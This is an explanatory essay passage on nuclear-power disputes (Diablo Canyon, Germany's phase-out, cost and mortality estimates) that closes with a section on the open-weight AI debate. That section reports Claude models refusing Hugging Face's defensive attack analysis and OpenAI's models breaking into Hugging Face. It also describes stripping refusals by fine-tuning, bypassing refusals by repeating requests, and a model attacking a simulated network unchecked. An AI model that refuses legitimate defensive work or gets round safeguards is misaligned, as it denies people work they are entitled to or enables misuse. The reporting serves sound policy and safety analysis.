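Each side also accused the other of backing the slower technology. Mariotte estimated that design approval, licensing and construction would take at least twenty years for the first of the advanced reactors Hansen favoured. Wind and solar grew from about 3% of the world's electricity in 2013 to about 15% in 2024, faster than the scientists' letter implied. But the world also generated more electricity from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2013, so renewables had not yet grown fast enough to resolve the scientists' concern.

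The hardest factual question is whether renewables with storage can do the same job as a reactor. NRDC's *Response to an Open Letter on the Future of Nuclear Power* complained that the scientists had ignored efficiency, which it credited with meeting more of America's growing energy needs over forty years than all other resources combined. Lovins had made essentially the same argument. Steve Clemmer of the Union of Concerned Scientists told IPS News that solar and wind carried none of the risks of nuclear power and were getting cheaper quickly. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, answers that sources which depend on the weather cannot supply steady power on their own, even with batteries. Its *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026) adds that a plant's heavy spinning turbines help keep the grid's frequency stable. Engineers can test these claims on real grids,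 but the answer will depend on how much storage and transmission a region is willing to pay for.

Some people would oppose nuclear power even if every question about it were answered. Mariotte wrote that "carbon is not the only environmental problem we face" and described the choice as one between renewable energy and energy extracted from the earth. Uranium is extracted, however safe the reactor. Some supporters of nuclear power put wild land first, as Siri did, and object to covering it with solar panels. High Country News describes a broader conflict between environmentalists determined to cut emissions and others equally determined to protect ecosystems, tribal lands and the communities next to energy projects.

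### The plan to close Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon separates these premises better than a new reactor would. PG&E had already built the plant, so the critics' strong arguments about construction cost and delay no longer applied. The dispute was about running costs, earthquakes, waste and what would replace the plant.

In 2016 PG&E announced that it would let Diablo Canyon's licences expire in 2024 and 2025. Environmental groups and unions endorsed the plan, which promised to replace the lost power with low-carbon sources and to support workers and the surrounding community. Friends of the Earth, which David Brower founded in 1969 after losing a fight over an earlier bargain with PG&E, says it worked with the company to reach the agreement.

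The agreement was incompletely theorised, meaning that the parties supported it for different reasons. Friends of the Earth feared an earthquake, and the unions wanted to protect their members. High Country News reports that PG&E did not want to pay for a new cooling system to comply with a state ban on drawing in seawater, a practice that kills fish. The company also faced cheaper renewables, and the plant could not easily adjust its output as solar production rose and fell. Governor Jerry Brown, who had protested against the plant's construction in the 1970s, signed off on the plan in 2018. His deputy, Gavin Newsom, had said in 2015 that he did not see the plant surviving beyond 2025.

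### Blackouts and a reprieve

In mid-August 2020 a heat wave pushed demand for electricity in California above supply, and grid operators imposed rolling blackouts. Diablo Canyon was still licensed, and its supporters asked what would happen after it closed. Opponents noted that a leak had shut down the plant for eight days that July, also during extreme heat. The following year, researchers at MIT and Stanford found that keeping it open would save billions of dollars, reduce emissions and help stabilise the grid. They calculated that replacing its output would take 90,000 acres of solar panels.

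Newsom, by now governor, changed his mind. In August 2022, at his urging, lawmakers agreed to lend PG&E $1.4 billion and exempt the plant from the cooling rule until 2030. PG&E had been undecided about whether to keep the plant open. Friends of the Earth, NRDC, Sierra Club California, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Environmental Working Group and a local group, Mothers for Peace, all wanted it to close on schedule. Two former energy secretaries, Ernest Moniz and Steven Chu, supported Newsom, as did Mothers for Nuclear, the Breakthrough Institute and Generation Atomic. The two sides had fought inside the Sierra Club in 1967, but by 2022 nearly all the established organisations favoured closure and the pro-nuclear environmentalists had their own organisations.

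Both sides could cite the next heat wave, over the Labor Day weekend of 2022. Batteries supplied about two gigawatts, roughly as much as Diablo Canyon, and helped prevent blackouts. But most large Californian batteries can sustain that output for only about four hours, which comes to eight gigawatt-hours. Diablo Canyon produced about 45 gigawatt-hours on an average day in 2020. Batteries can therefore replace the plant during a dangerous evening peak, but other sources have to generate the electricity they store. High Country News expected that closing the plant in 2022 would have meant burning more gas. A later closure might not increase gas use if enough new wind and solar farms were built first.

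### Licensed to 2045, allowed to run to 2030

On 2 April 2026 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed both reactors' licences for twenty years. The first now expires on 2 November 2044 and the second on 26 August 2045 (NRC, 2026). State law still requires both reactors to stop operating by 2030. The plant supplied about 10% of the state's electricity in 2024, according to the California Governor's Office (2026).

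The safety arguments have hardly changed. Opponents point to a fault discovered in 2008, only 2,000 feet from the plant, and to parts of the ageing structure that may have become brittle. *Current Status*, by Hayes, the commission's senior inspector there, reports that every performance indicator was green in 2025 and that inspectors rated all six problems they found green, the mildest category. These results are evidence that PG&E runs the plant competently, but they provide little evidence of how the reactors would withstand a rare, very large earthquake.

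Money has become a bigger part of the dispute. At a briefing that environmental groups held for legislative staff on 14 August 2026, the attorney John Geesman, a former member of the state's energy commission, said Diablo Canyon had cost $1.7 billion more than it had earned since November 2024. *Environmental Orgs Sound Alarm on Extending Diablo Canyon's Operations into 2045* (Yamamura, 2026) reports Geesman's estimate that the extension to 2030 costs $71 per metric ton of emissions avoided, twice the price of a carbon credit. He added PG&E's forecast losses to the state and federal subsidies and divided the total, more than $2.5 billion, by 34.5 million tons. A study from the University of California, Santa Barbara, cited in *A 15-year Diablo Extension is a Vote Against Energy Affordability!* (Delfino, 2026), found that PG&E would collect $2.65 billion in excess fees from customers between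 2023 and 2030.

The American Nuclear Society, by contrast, cites an MIT analysis that found running the plant to 2045 would save customers between $7.6 billion and more than $20 billion. Geesman compared the plant's costs with what its electricity earned, while the MIT analysis compared keeping the plant with other ways California might meet its needs. A plant can lose money at market prices and still cost less than its replacement. Even this apparently financial question therefore depends on what the state would build instead, and uncertainty about that is why the MIT range is so wide.

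Supporters wanted a decision in 2026 because PG&E needs about two years to obtain fuel. In August, 54 local officials asked the state to act quickly (Baustin, 2026, *Local officials push Sacramento to extend nuclear power plant operations*). Days later, Newsom told reporters that the next administration would have to decide (Baustin, 2026, *Gavin Newsom says he won't extend operations for California's sole nuclear power*). Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate to succeed him, avoided endorsing nuclear power during his campaign (Patteson, 2026, *Becerra avoids backing nuclear energy in bid to govern power-starved California*). The legislative session ended on 31 August with the question still open.

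### Where the organisations stand

The American groups that opposed nuclear power in the 1970s have changed their positions very little. The Sierra Club still opposes new reactors under a national policy that its board readopted in 2024. Friends of the Earth wants all electricity to come from renewable sources and lobbies states to close nuclear plants. Its page on nuclear power, written before Diablo Canyon's 2022 extension, lists the plant among the group's victories. In 2014, Greenpeace USA sided with the 311 groups whose reply called for an end to nuclear power.

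NRDC's objections are more conditional. A spokesman did say in 2013 that the world gained nothing from "substituting one set of environmental nightmares for another", but the organisation's written reply to Hansen mainly argued that energy efficiency was quicker and cheaper. Evidence about cost and speed could in principle answer that argument, but it could not resolve the objections of Friends of the Earth, which regards nuclear power as too dangerous as well as too expensive.

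The American Nuclear Society asked California's legislature in August 2026 to let Diablo Canyon run until 2045, citing growing electricity demand from AI and electric cars. Many of the society's more than 12,000 members depend on the industry for their careers, so its support is less surprising than an environmental group's. Pro-nuclear environmentalists have had more trouble changing the older organisations from within. Generation Atomic collected signatures in 2021 to change the Sierra Club's nuclear policy, but the board kept it. In October 2026, Greens For Nuclear Energy succeeded in the Green Party of England and Wales, where members could vote on the policy themselves.

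## What opposition to nuclear power cost

Whether the older organisations were right to keep their positions depends partly on what happened where opponents of nuclear power got their way. Any estimate of the deaths or carbon dioxide emissions that resulted from their opposition depends on what generated electricity in place of the reactors, how much harm that did, and how much of the change campaigners caused. Economists have measured the replacement and its effects fairly well in a few places. They know much less about the campaigners' part, and leaving it out of the estimate amounts to assuming that campaigners caused the whole change.

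### What replaces a reactor

Because electricity is expensive to store, when a reactor stops, other plants have to replace its output almost immediately. Grid operators generally call on the plants with the lowest running costs first, as IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) explains. Wind farms and solar panels burn no fuel, so they are usually already producing all they can, and the plants with spare capacity mostly burn coal or gas. In the short run, fossil fuels therefore tend to replace a reactor's output, even in a region building a lot of wind and solar power.

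It is harder to trace what replaces nuclear power over ten or twenty years. A utility that cancels a planned reactor might build a coal plant, a gas plant or a wind farm. It might also help customers use less electricity, as Amory Lovins recommended, or run its old reactors for longer. Not all opponents of nuclear power expected renewables to fill the gap. Many leading environmental thinkers and groups preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel", according to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020).

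The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, provides an unusually clear example of what replaces nuclear power in the short run. In 1985 it shut down three reactors at Browns Ferry and two at Sequoyah, which stayed shut for years. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini 2014) compares the monthly output of TVA's other large plants in the eighteen months before and after the shutdowns. The dams generated slightly less, partly because of a drought. Coal plants replaced the lost nuclear electricity roughly unit for unit, and a single plant, Paradise, supplied about a quarter of the replacement.

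Severnini then examined air-quality readings and almost 56,000 birth records from counties with coal plants. Around Paradise, airborne particle levels rose from the 40s to the 50s in micrograms per cubic metre. Babies born there after the shutdown weighed about 134 grams less, relative to births in counties where coal plants had not changed output. In Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, Severnini called the size of the drop "really, really surprising". The estimate is at least twice what earlier research on air pollution would predict, and it comes from one county. In the county with the second-largest increase in coal power, particle levels rose by a similar amount from a lower starting point, but birth weight did not fall detectably. The evidence that coal replaced the reactors is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much harm the coal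 did.

TVA also had good reasons to close the plants. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and an outside review found that operators might not be able to shut down Sequoyah's reactors safely in an accident. Severnini attributes the stricter inspections to the public backlash after Three Mile Island. But to avoid burning more coal, TVA would have had to run reactors with known safety problems, and Severnini does not put a value on any accidents the shutdown prevented.

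Gas, like coal, can replace lost nuclear power. When the San Onofre plant in California stopped running in 2012, gas plants within the state filled the gap, which raised costs and carbon emissions, according to a study by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman that is summarised in Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. A newer analysis, *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, removed nuclear power from a model of the American grid, and coal, gas and oil plants made up the difference. The simulation used the existing grid, so it cannot show what the country would build if it had decades to prepare.

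### Germany's phase-out

Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with local opposition to a plant at Wyhl and produced several organisations, including the Green Party. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces the country's later phase-out of nuclear power. The coalition government of 1998 to 2005, which included the Greens, decided to phase it out slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then returned to a phase-out in 2011 after the Fukushima accident and mass protests. It closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors by that August, and the last ones shut down in April 2023.

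Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated what the closure of the first half of this capacity cost. They used hourly data from power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. In AI Impacts' summary, the closures added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 premature deaths a year through air pollution. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion a year. Electricity prices also rose, so most power producers profited at their customers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

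In the published version, Makarin and colleagues put the total cost of the phase-out at three to eight billion euros a year. Any such total depends heavily on the monetary value economists assign to a death. But even without counting deaths, the phase-out's benefit would have to be seventeen times larger to match its operating and climate costs. People who put a much higher price on the risk of a meltdown could still favour the phase-out.

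The method works best for the first few years, when the question is how much electricity existing power stations generated. It is less reliable for later years because, if Germany had kept its reactors, it might have closed coal plants sooner or built fewer wind farms, and hourly data from 2011 cannot show which.

The case that campaigners caused this phase-out is stronger than for almost any other, because a party that grew out of their movement helped write the first version. But Merkel's government overturned that version before the Fukushima accident, so the movement could not close the plants by itself. The accident might not have closed them by itself either, since France, where anti-nuclear protesters had been much less successful, kept its reactors afterwards.

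The two causes are difficult to separate because accidents strengthen movements. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of fallout from Chernobyl. After controlling for earlier views on nuclear power, Mehic found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered the Swedish parliament in 1988.

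### Estimates for the whole world

In March 2013, *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, by Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Eight months later, Hansen and three other scientists published their open letter to environmentalists.

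They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the electricity that reactors generated in each country. Reactors that produced more than 65% of their maximum output counted as replacements for coal, and the rest as replacements for gas. Worldwide, coal made up about 95% of the fossil fuel electricity replaced. They then multiplied the electricity by each fuel's deaths per terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours): 28.67 for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. The figure for coal could be four times too high or too low. The choice of fuel matters even more. If gas had replaced all the reactors, the same death rates would give about 180,000 deaths instead of 1.84 million.

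Kharecha and Hansen defended the assumption about coal by arguing that nuclear plants resemble coal plants in size, cost and hours of operation, and that renewables other than dams supplied very little electricity in those years. After Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published a critique, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* that they had treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels or had picked out the worst estimates for coal. Whatever the right number is, it measures the good done by reactors that ran, so it can't be used as an estimate of the harm done by people who opposed other reactors.

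Makarin and colleagues estimated how many reactors went unbuilt after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. They compared the growth in operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever operated reactors. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year, which comes to 389 unbuilt reactors over 34 countries and 38 years. They then used satellite measurements of haze to estimate how much cleaner the air became in cities near new nuclear plants, and converted this into life expectancy. They estimated that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life, and multiplied this by the number of unbuilt reactors to get a worldwide loss of about 318 million years of life.

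The three economists warn readers not to take this total literally, partly because their pollution data begin in 2001. Another reason for caution is that the fall in growth more than doubled when they allowed for national income, which would also more than double the number of missing reactors. They also appear to have multiplied a count of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, although many plants have more than one reactor.

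The more basic problem is that a comparison of the years before and after 1986 attributes the effects of everything else that changed to Chernobyl. For the United States, Makarin and colleagues extended the earlier trend and concluded that the country was missing 173 reactors. But only two American reactors begun after 1978 have been completed, both at Vogtle in Georgia. The reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered years earlier, and growth would have stopped once utilities finished them, even without Chernobyl. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as only one of the technology's problems.

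Makarin and colleagues have better evidence about who took advantage of the Chernobyl accident. After 1986, but not before, members of Congress who had received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began giving many more anti-nuclear speeches, while those sponsored by other unions did not. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. These are correlations, but they suggest that wealthy fossil-fuel interests joined environmentalists in opposing nuclear power and share the blame.

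The same research shows how opposition to new reactors can make the accidents that opponents fear more likely. After Chernobyl, democracies kept using their old reactors instead of replacing them, and their reactors became almost four years older on average relative to those elsewhere. Older reactors and older designs have had more accidents.

### Why American utilities stopped building

American utilities cancelled eighty planned nuclear plants between 1974 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. That count comes from *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (Penney 2022), a pro-nuclear essay that harshly criticizes environmentalists but holds the industry largely responsible for its own decline. Demand for electricity grew by 7.3% a year from 1960 to 1973, but by only 2.2% a year over the next nine years. The time it took demand to double therefore rose from roughly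 ten years to about 32, and utilities had ordered far more plants than they needed.

Utilities were also paying more to borrow. IFP puts construction at 60% to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, whereas fuel can be most of the cost of electricity from gas, so high interest rates are especially damaging to nuclear power. Over ten years, a debt of $1 billion grows to $1.6 billion at 5% interest and to $3.1 billion at 12%. Delays make this worse because the utility pays interest for longer before it has any electricity to sell.

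Cheap gas matters mainly in the later period and does not explain the cancellations of the 1970s. Between 2010 and 2022, gas rose from 24% to 40% of American electricity, and a typical gas plant takes only about two years to build. Together with cheaper renewables, cheap gas put several working reactors at risk of early closure.

Comparisons between countries have not resolved the matter. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) lists only a handful of statistical studies of how accidents affected nuclear policy and construction. In one, Fuhrmann found that countries built more reactors as they grew richer, which fits the view that demand drove construction.

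### How far safety rules raised costs, and who wanted them

Reactors that American companies started in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much per unit of capacity as those started ten years earlier. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined construction costs for 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, and they rose even among plants with the same standard reactor design. Engineers usually expect a technology's cost to fall as companies gain experience with it.

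To find out why, the researchers divided the cost of one common design into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that went into the plant itself. Safety rules were one cause. According to IFP, this research attributes at least 30% of the increase to regulation, while a 1980 study found that new rules between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176%. The two percentages cover different years, and the first is a share of an increase, while the second means that a plant cost almost three times as much as before.

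Rule changes during construction were particularly expensive because workers had to remove and redo finished work. Paperwork also slowed them down. When two components at Diablo Canyon got in each other's way, workers had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times, and workers often moved to another job for days or weeks while they waited. A 1980 study found that nearly three-quarters of nuclear construction workers' hours were lost or unproductive, partly because of ordinary bad management, such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas.

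Campaigners helped bring about some of the rules. Environmental groups brought the Calvert Cliffs lawsuit, which forced regulators to review the environmental effects of every plant and so lengthened construction. Designers of nuclear plants had not considered earthquakes before the Bodega Bay campaign, and the money later builders spent on earthquake protection also made plants safer. Other rules had little to do with protest. Regulators wrote tornado standards after a company applied to build in a tornado-prone area. The changes after Three Mile Island responded to an accident that most experts had considered extremely unlikely, and added an estimated 10% to labour costs and 15% to material costs.

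AI Impacts could not determine whether activists had deliberately pursued stricter rules to slow nuclear power or whether regulators simply had no reason to care about building plants. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that costs rose because of policy choices, since several other countries avoided the increase. If so, the increase was avoidable, but politicians, regulators and utilities all took part in those choices.

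The most direct statistical evidence on opposition comes from *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, which compares American states. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. High wages and expensive land are therefore less likely explanations, because they should have raised the cost of both. The study calls this only "suggestive evidence" that local opposition mattered. Pro-environmental states may also have had stricter officials, or utilities that chose more difficult sites, and the comparison does not show how much of the extra cost campaigners caused.

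If opponents of nuclear power did have much influence, the consequences were large. AI Impacts estimated that if cheaper reactors generated another fifth of US electricity, replacing coal would save about 20,000 lives and $16 billion in direct costs each year. Replacing gas would save about 2,000 lives and almost no money. The estimate uses South Korean construction costs, which no independent auditor has checked.

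### A worked example

Diablo Canyon produced about 16.5 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2020. A gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so replacing all of that output with gas would add about 6.6 million tonnes a year. John Geesman's estimate at the environmental groups' briefing implies a similar figure, nearly 7 million tonnes a year.

The plant is still running, so these emissions are hypothetical. The calculation assumes that the plant closed on schedule and that campaigners were responsible for either 10% or 50% of the decision. Both shares are illustrative. The table also includes a broader measure, which uses Kharecha and Hansen's factors to add emissions from producing and transporting gas and subtract those from the nuclear fuel cycle.

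| Extra emissions per year, in millions of tonnes | Total | 10% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From burning the gas (0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour) | 6.6 | 0.66 | 3.3 |
| Over the whole fuel cycle (0.54 tonnes per megawatt-hour) | 8.9 | 0.89 | 4.4 |

Using the broader measure raises the result by about a third. If wind and solar farms supplied half of the replacement electricity, every number in the table would halve. Raising the share from 10% to 50% multiplies the result by five, and shares well outside that range are also consistent with the historical record.

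The term "share" is ambiguous here, but a 10% share could reasonably mean that campaigners raised the probability of closure by ten percentage points. PG&E also had commercial reasons to close the plant. The campaigners' share is zero if those reasons would have been enough on their own, but it could be close to 100% if PG&E was undecided and the 2016 agreement with environmental groups and unions settled the matter. Several causes can each have a share near 100% if the closure needed all of them, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

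The evidence supports a fairly confident judgement that Germany's closure of working reactors while coal plants were still available caused deaths and financial losses, and that the anti-nuclear movement contributed substantially to the closures. The case against American campaigners is much weaker, because nobody has separated their effect on the plants that utilities cancelled in the 1970s from the effects of falling demand growth, expensive credit and badly run construction. A defensible estimate of their share could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half. Nor has anyone reliably measured how many accidents those cancellations prevented.

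## The dispute over open-weight AI models

Governments can reverse a decision about a reactor, as California did with Diablo Canyon, but a company that publishes an AI model's weights cannot take them back, because it cannot delete other people's copies. Some people in AI safety therefore want to keep the most capable models closed. Others think closed models create a worse danger by leaving a few companies in charge of the technology.

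### Why nobody can undo a release

Most safeguards on a closed model, such as separate programs that flag suspicious questions and answers, work only while the model runs on computers the company controls. The exception is training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

A model's refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. If the examples show the model answering harmful requests, it learns to stop refusing them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describe this as cheap and easy in *Beyond the Binary*. They also cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly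 used Meta's models.

An attacker may not need to change the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by repeating the request a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, seemed to resist such tricks better than its Chinese rivals. But CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

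The same access also has benefits. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires the weights.

### Two theories of danger

On one theory, the main danger is that harmful capabilities will spread to people whom nobody can monitor or stop. AISI measured how quickly this could happen with hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

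The other theory holds that the main danger is a handful of companies controlling a technology everyone depends on. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that these companies could also shape regulation to keep out new competitors. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presents widely available AI as protection against such control.

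Supporters of both theories give safety as their reason. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter at the centre of the dispute, says openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, answers that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments that might use AI to gain permanent military superiority.

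Part of the disagreement is factual. The letter claims that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes an incident that month that supported this claim. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the attack. They refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

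Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders in every field. He worries that someone with a capable enough model could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks attackers have the advantage in hacking for now. Both sides could be right about different fields, since a company can often repair software in days but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. Testing could settle much of this, but not how much misuse people should tolerate to avoid depending on a few companies.

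### July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in blind tests developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. It had a practical reason to let others run the model, because within three days of the launch demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports.

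On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the American government might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several restrictions in 2025. One would have put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, effectively barring Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Another would have made American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation had blocked these plans, but some of those opponents had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source said that leading AI companies or their allies had proposed a ban every three to five months, but Axios did not name them.

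Later that week, officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", though the administration still generally supported open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable had probably come out too late to influence Kimi K3.

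Government tests released on 23 July suggested that Kimi K3 was less dangerous than its rankings implied. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to break into. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

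The open letter followed on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. It conceded that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them, but argued against prohibiting them. It asked the government to give startups more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It defended ordinary distillation while accepting targeted legal action against unlawful copying, and it did not mention China.

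OpenAI and Google were missing from the first list of signatories but joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Days earlier, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 on 3 August. Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign.

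*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July under a modified version of a permissive software licence. Amodei replied to the letter the same day. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model.

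He proposed three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release for hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend).

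Just Security regards the second proposal as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's main open competitors based on unproven allegations, but endorses the third. Yet mandatory testing could also heavily restrict open models. If testers assume users can remove an open model's safeguards, they have to judge the model by what it can do without those safeguards. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its developer can monitor users. The same test could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market without any law that singles them out. Amodei thinks better training methods may make open models safer, which would narrow the difference.

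### Where the campaigners stand

The July letter divided companies much more visibly than it divided campaigners. By 3 August, none of the main groups that campaign for a pause or for safety laws had signed it, nor had any of the leading AI-ethics centres. Their absence is weak evidence about their views, because the letter was mainly an appeal from the technology industry.

Some AI safety campaigners have opposed open weights for years. In September 2023 Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI US, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against its release of model weights. But groups that want to halt development of the most capable systems also object to frontier companies building them with closed weights.

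Researchers who study the inside of models have more to gain from openness. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that builds open models and does safety research, signed the letter, as did Goodfire, a company that studies how models reach their answers. OpenAI also signed the letter, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools to slow AI development. A person can consistently want outsiders to study today's models and worry about much more powerful ones.

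Many AI-ethics critics worry about concentrated corporate power, but this does not necessarily lead them to support the letter. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for an open internet, was among the first to sign. But Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, with David Gray Widder and Meredith Whittaker, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that publishing weights does little to spread power, because a few large companies still control the computing power and data needed to build and run large models. Three of the signatories, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, supply much of that computing power. A critic who accepts this argument can distrust both the letter and Anthropic's reply.

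### Tiered release

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues suggest tiered release, in which evidence about a model's risks determines how openly its developer may share it. Some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were roughly 400 times larger than others, so a single rule would make little sense. Under a tiered system, developers could share more capable models if evidence showed they could control the risks, and would limit or refuse access if there was a credible threat of misuse.

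Özcan and colleagues object that one company can now judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent with hardly any testing. Anthropic's proposal includes a simple tier that would exempt less capable models from testing. A proposal in Just Security would let any model, domestic or foreign, into the American market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to run tests of this kind. The European Union already has a voluntary code that advises developers of open and closed models to take safety measures before release, especially for open models, because they are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

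A single developer outside any tiered scheme can undermine it by publishing what the others withhold. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. Uren cites reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and suspects that it will not tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long.

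### What governments have done since

In early August, the White House chose a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly exempts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

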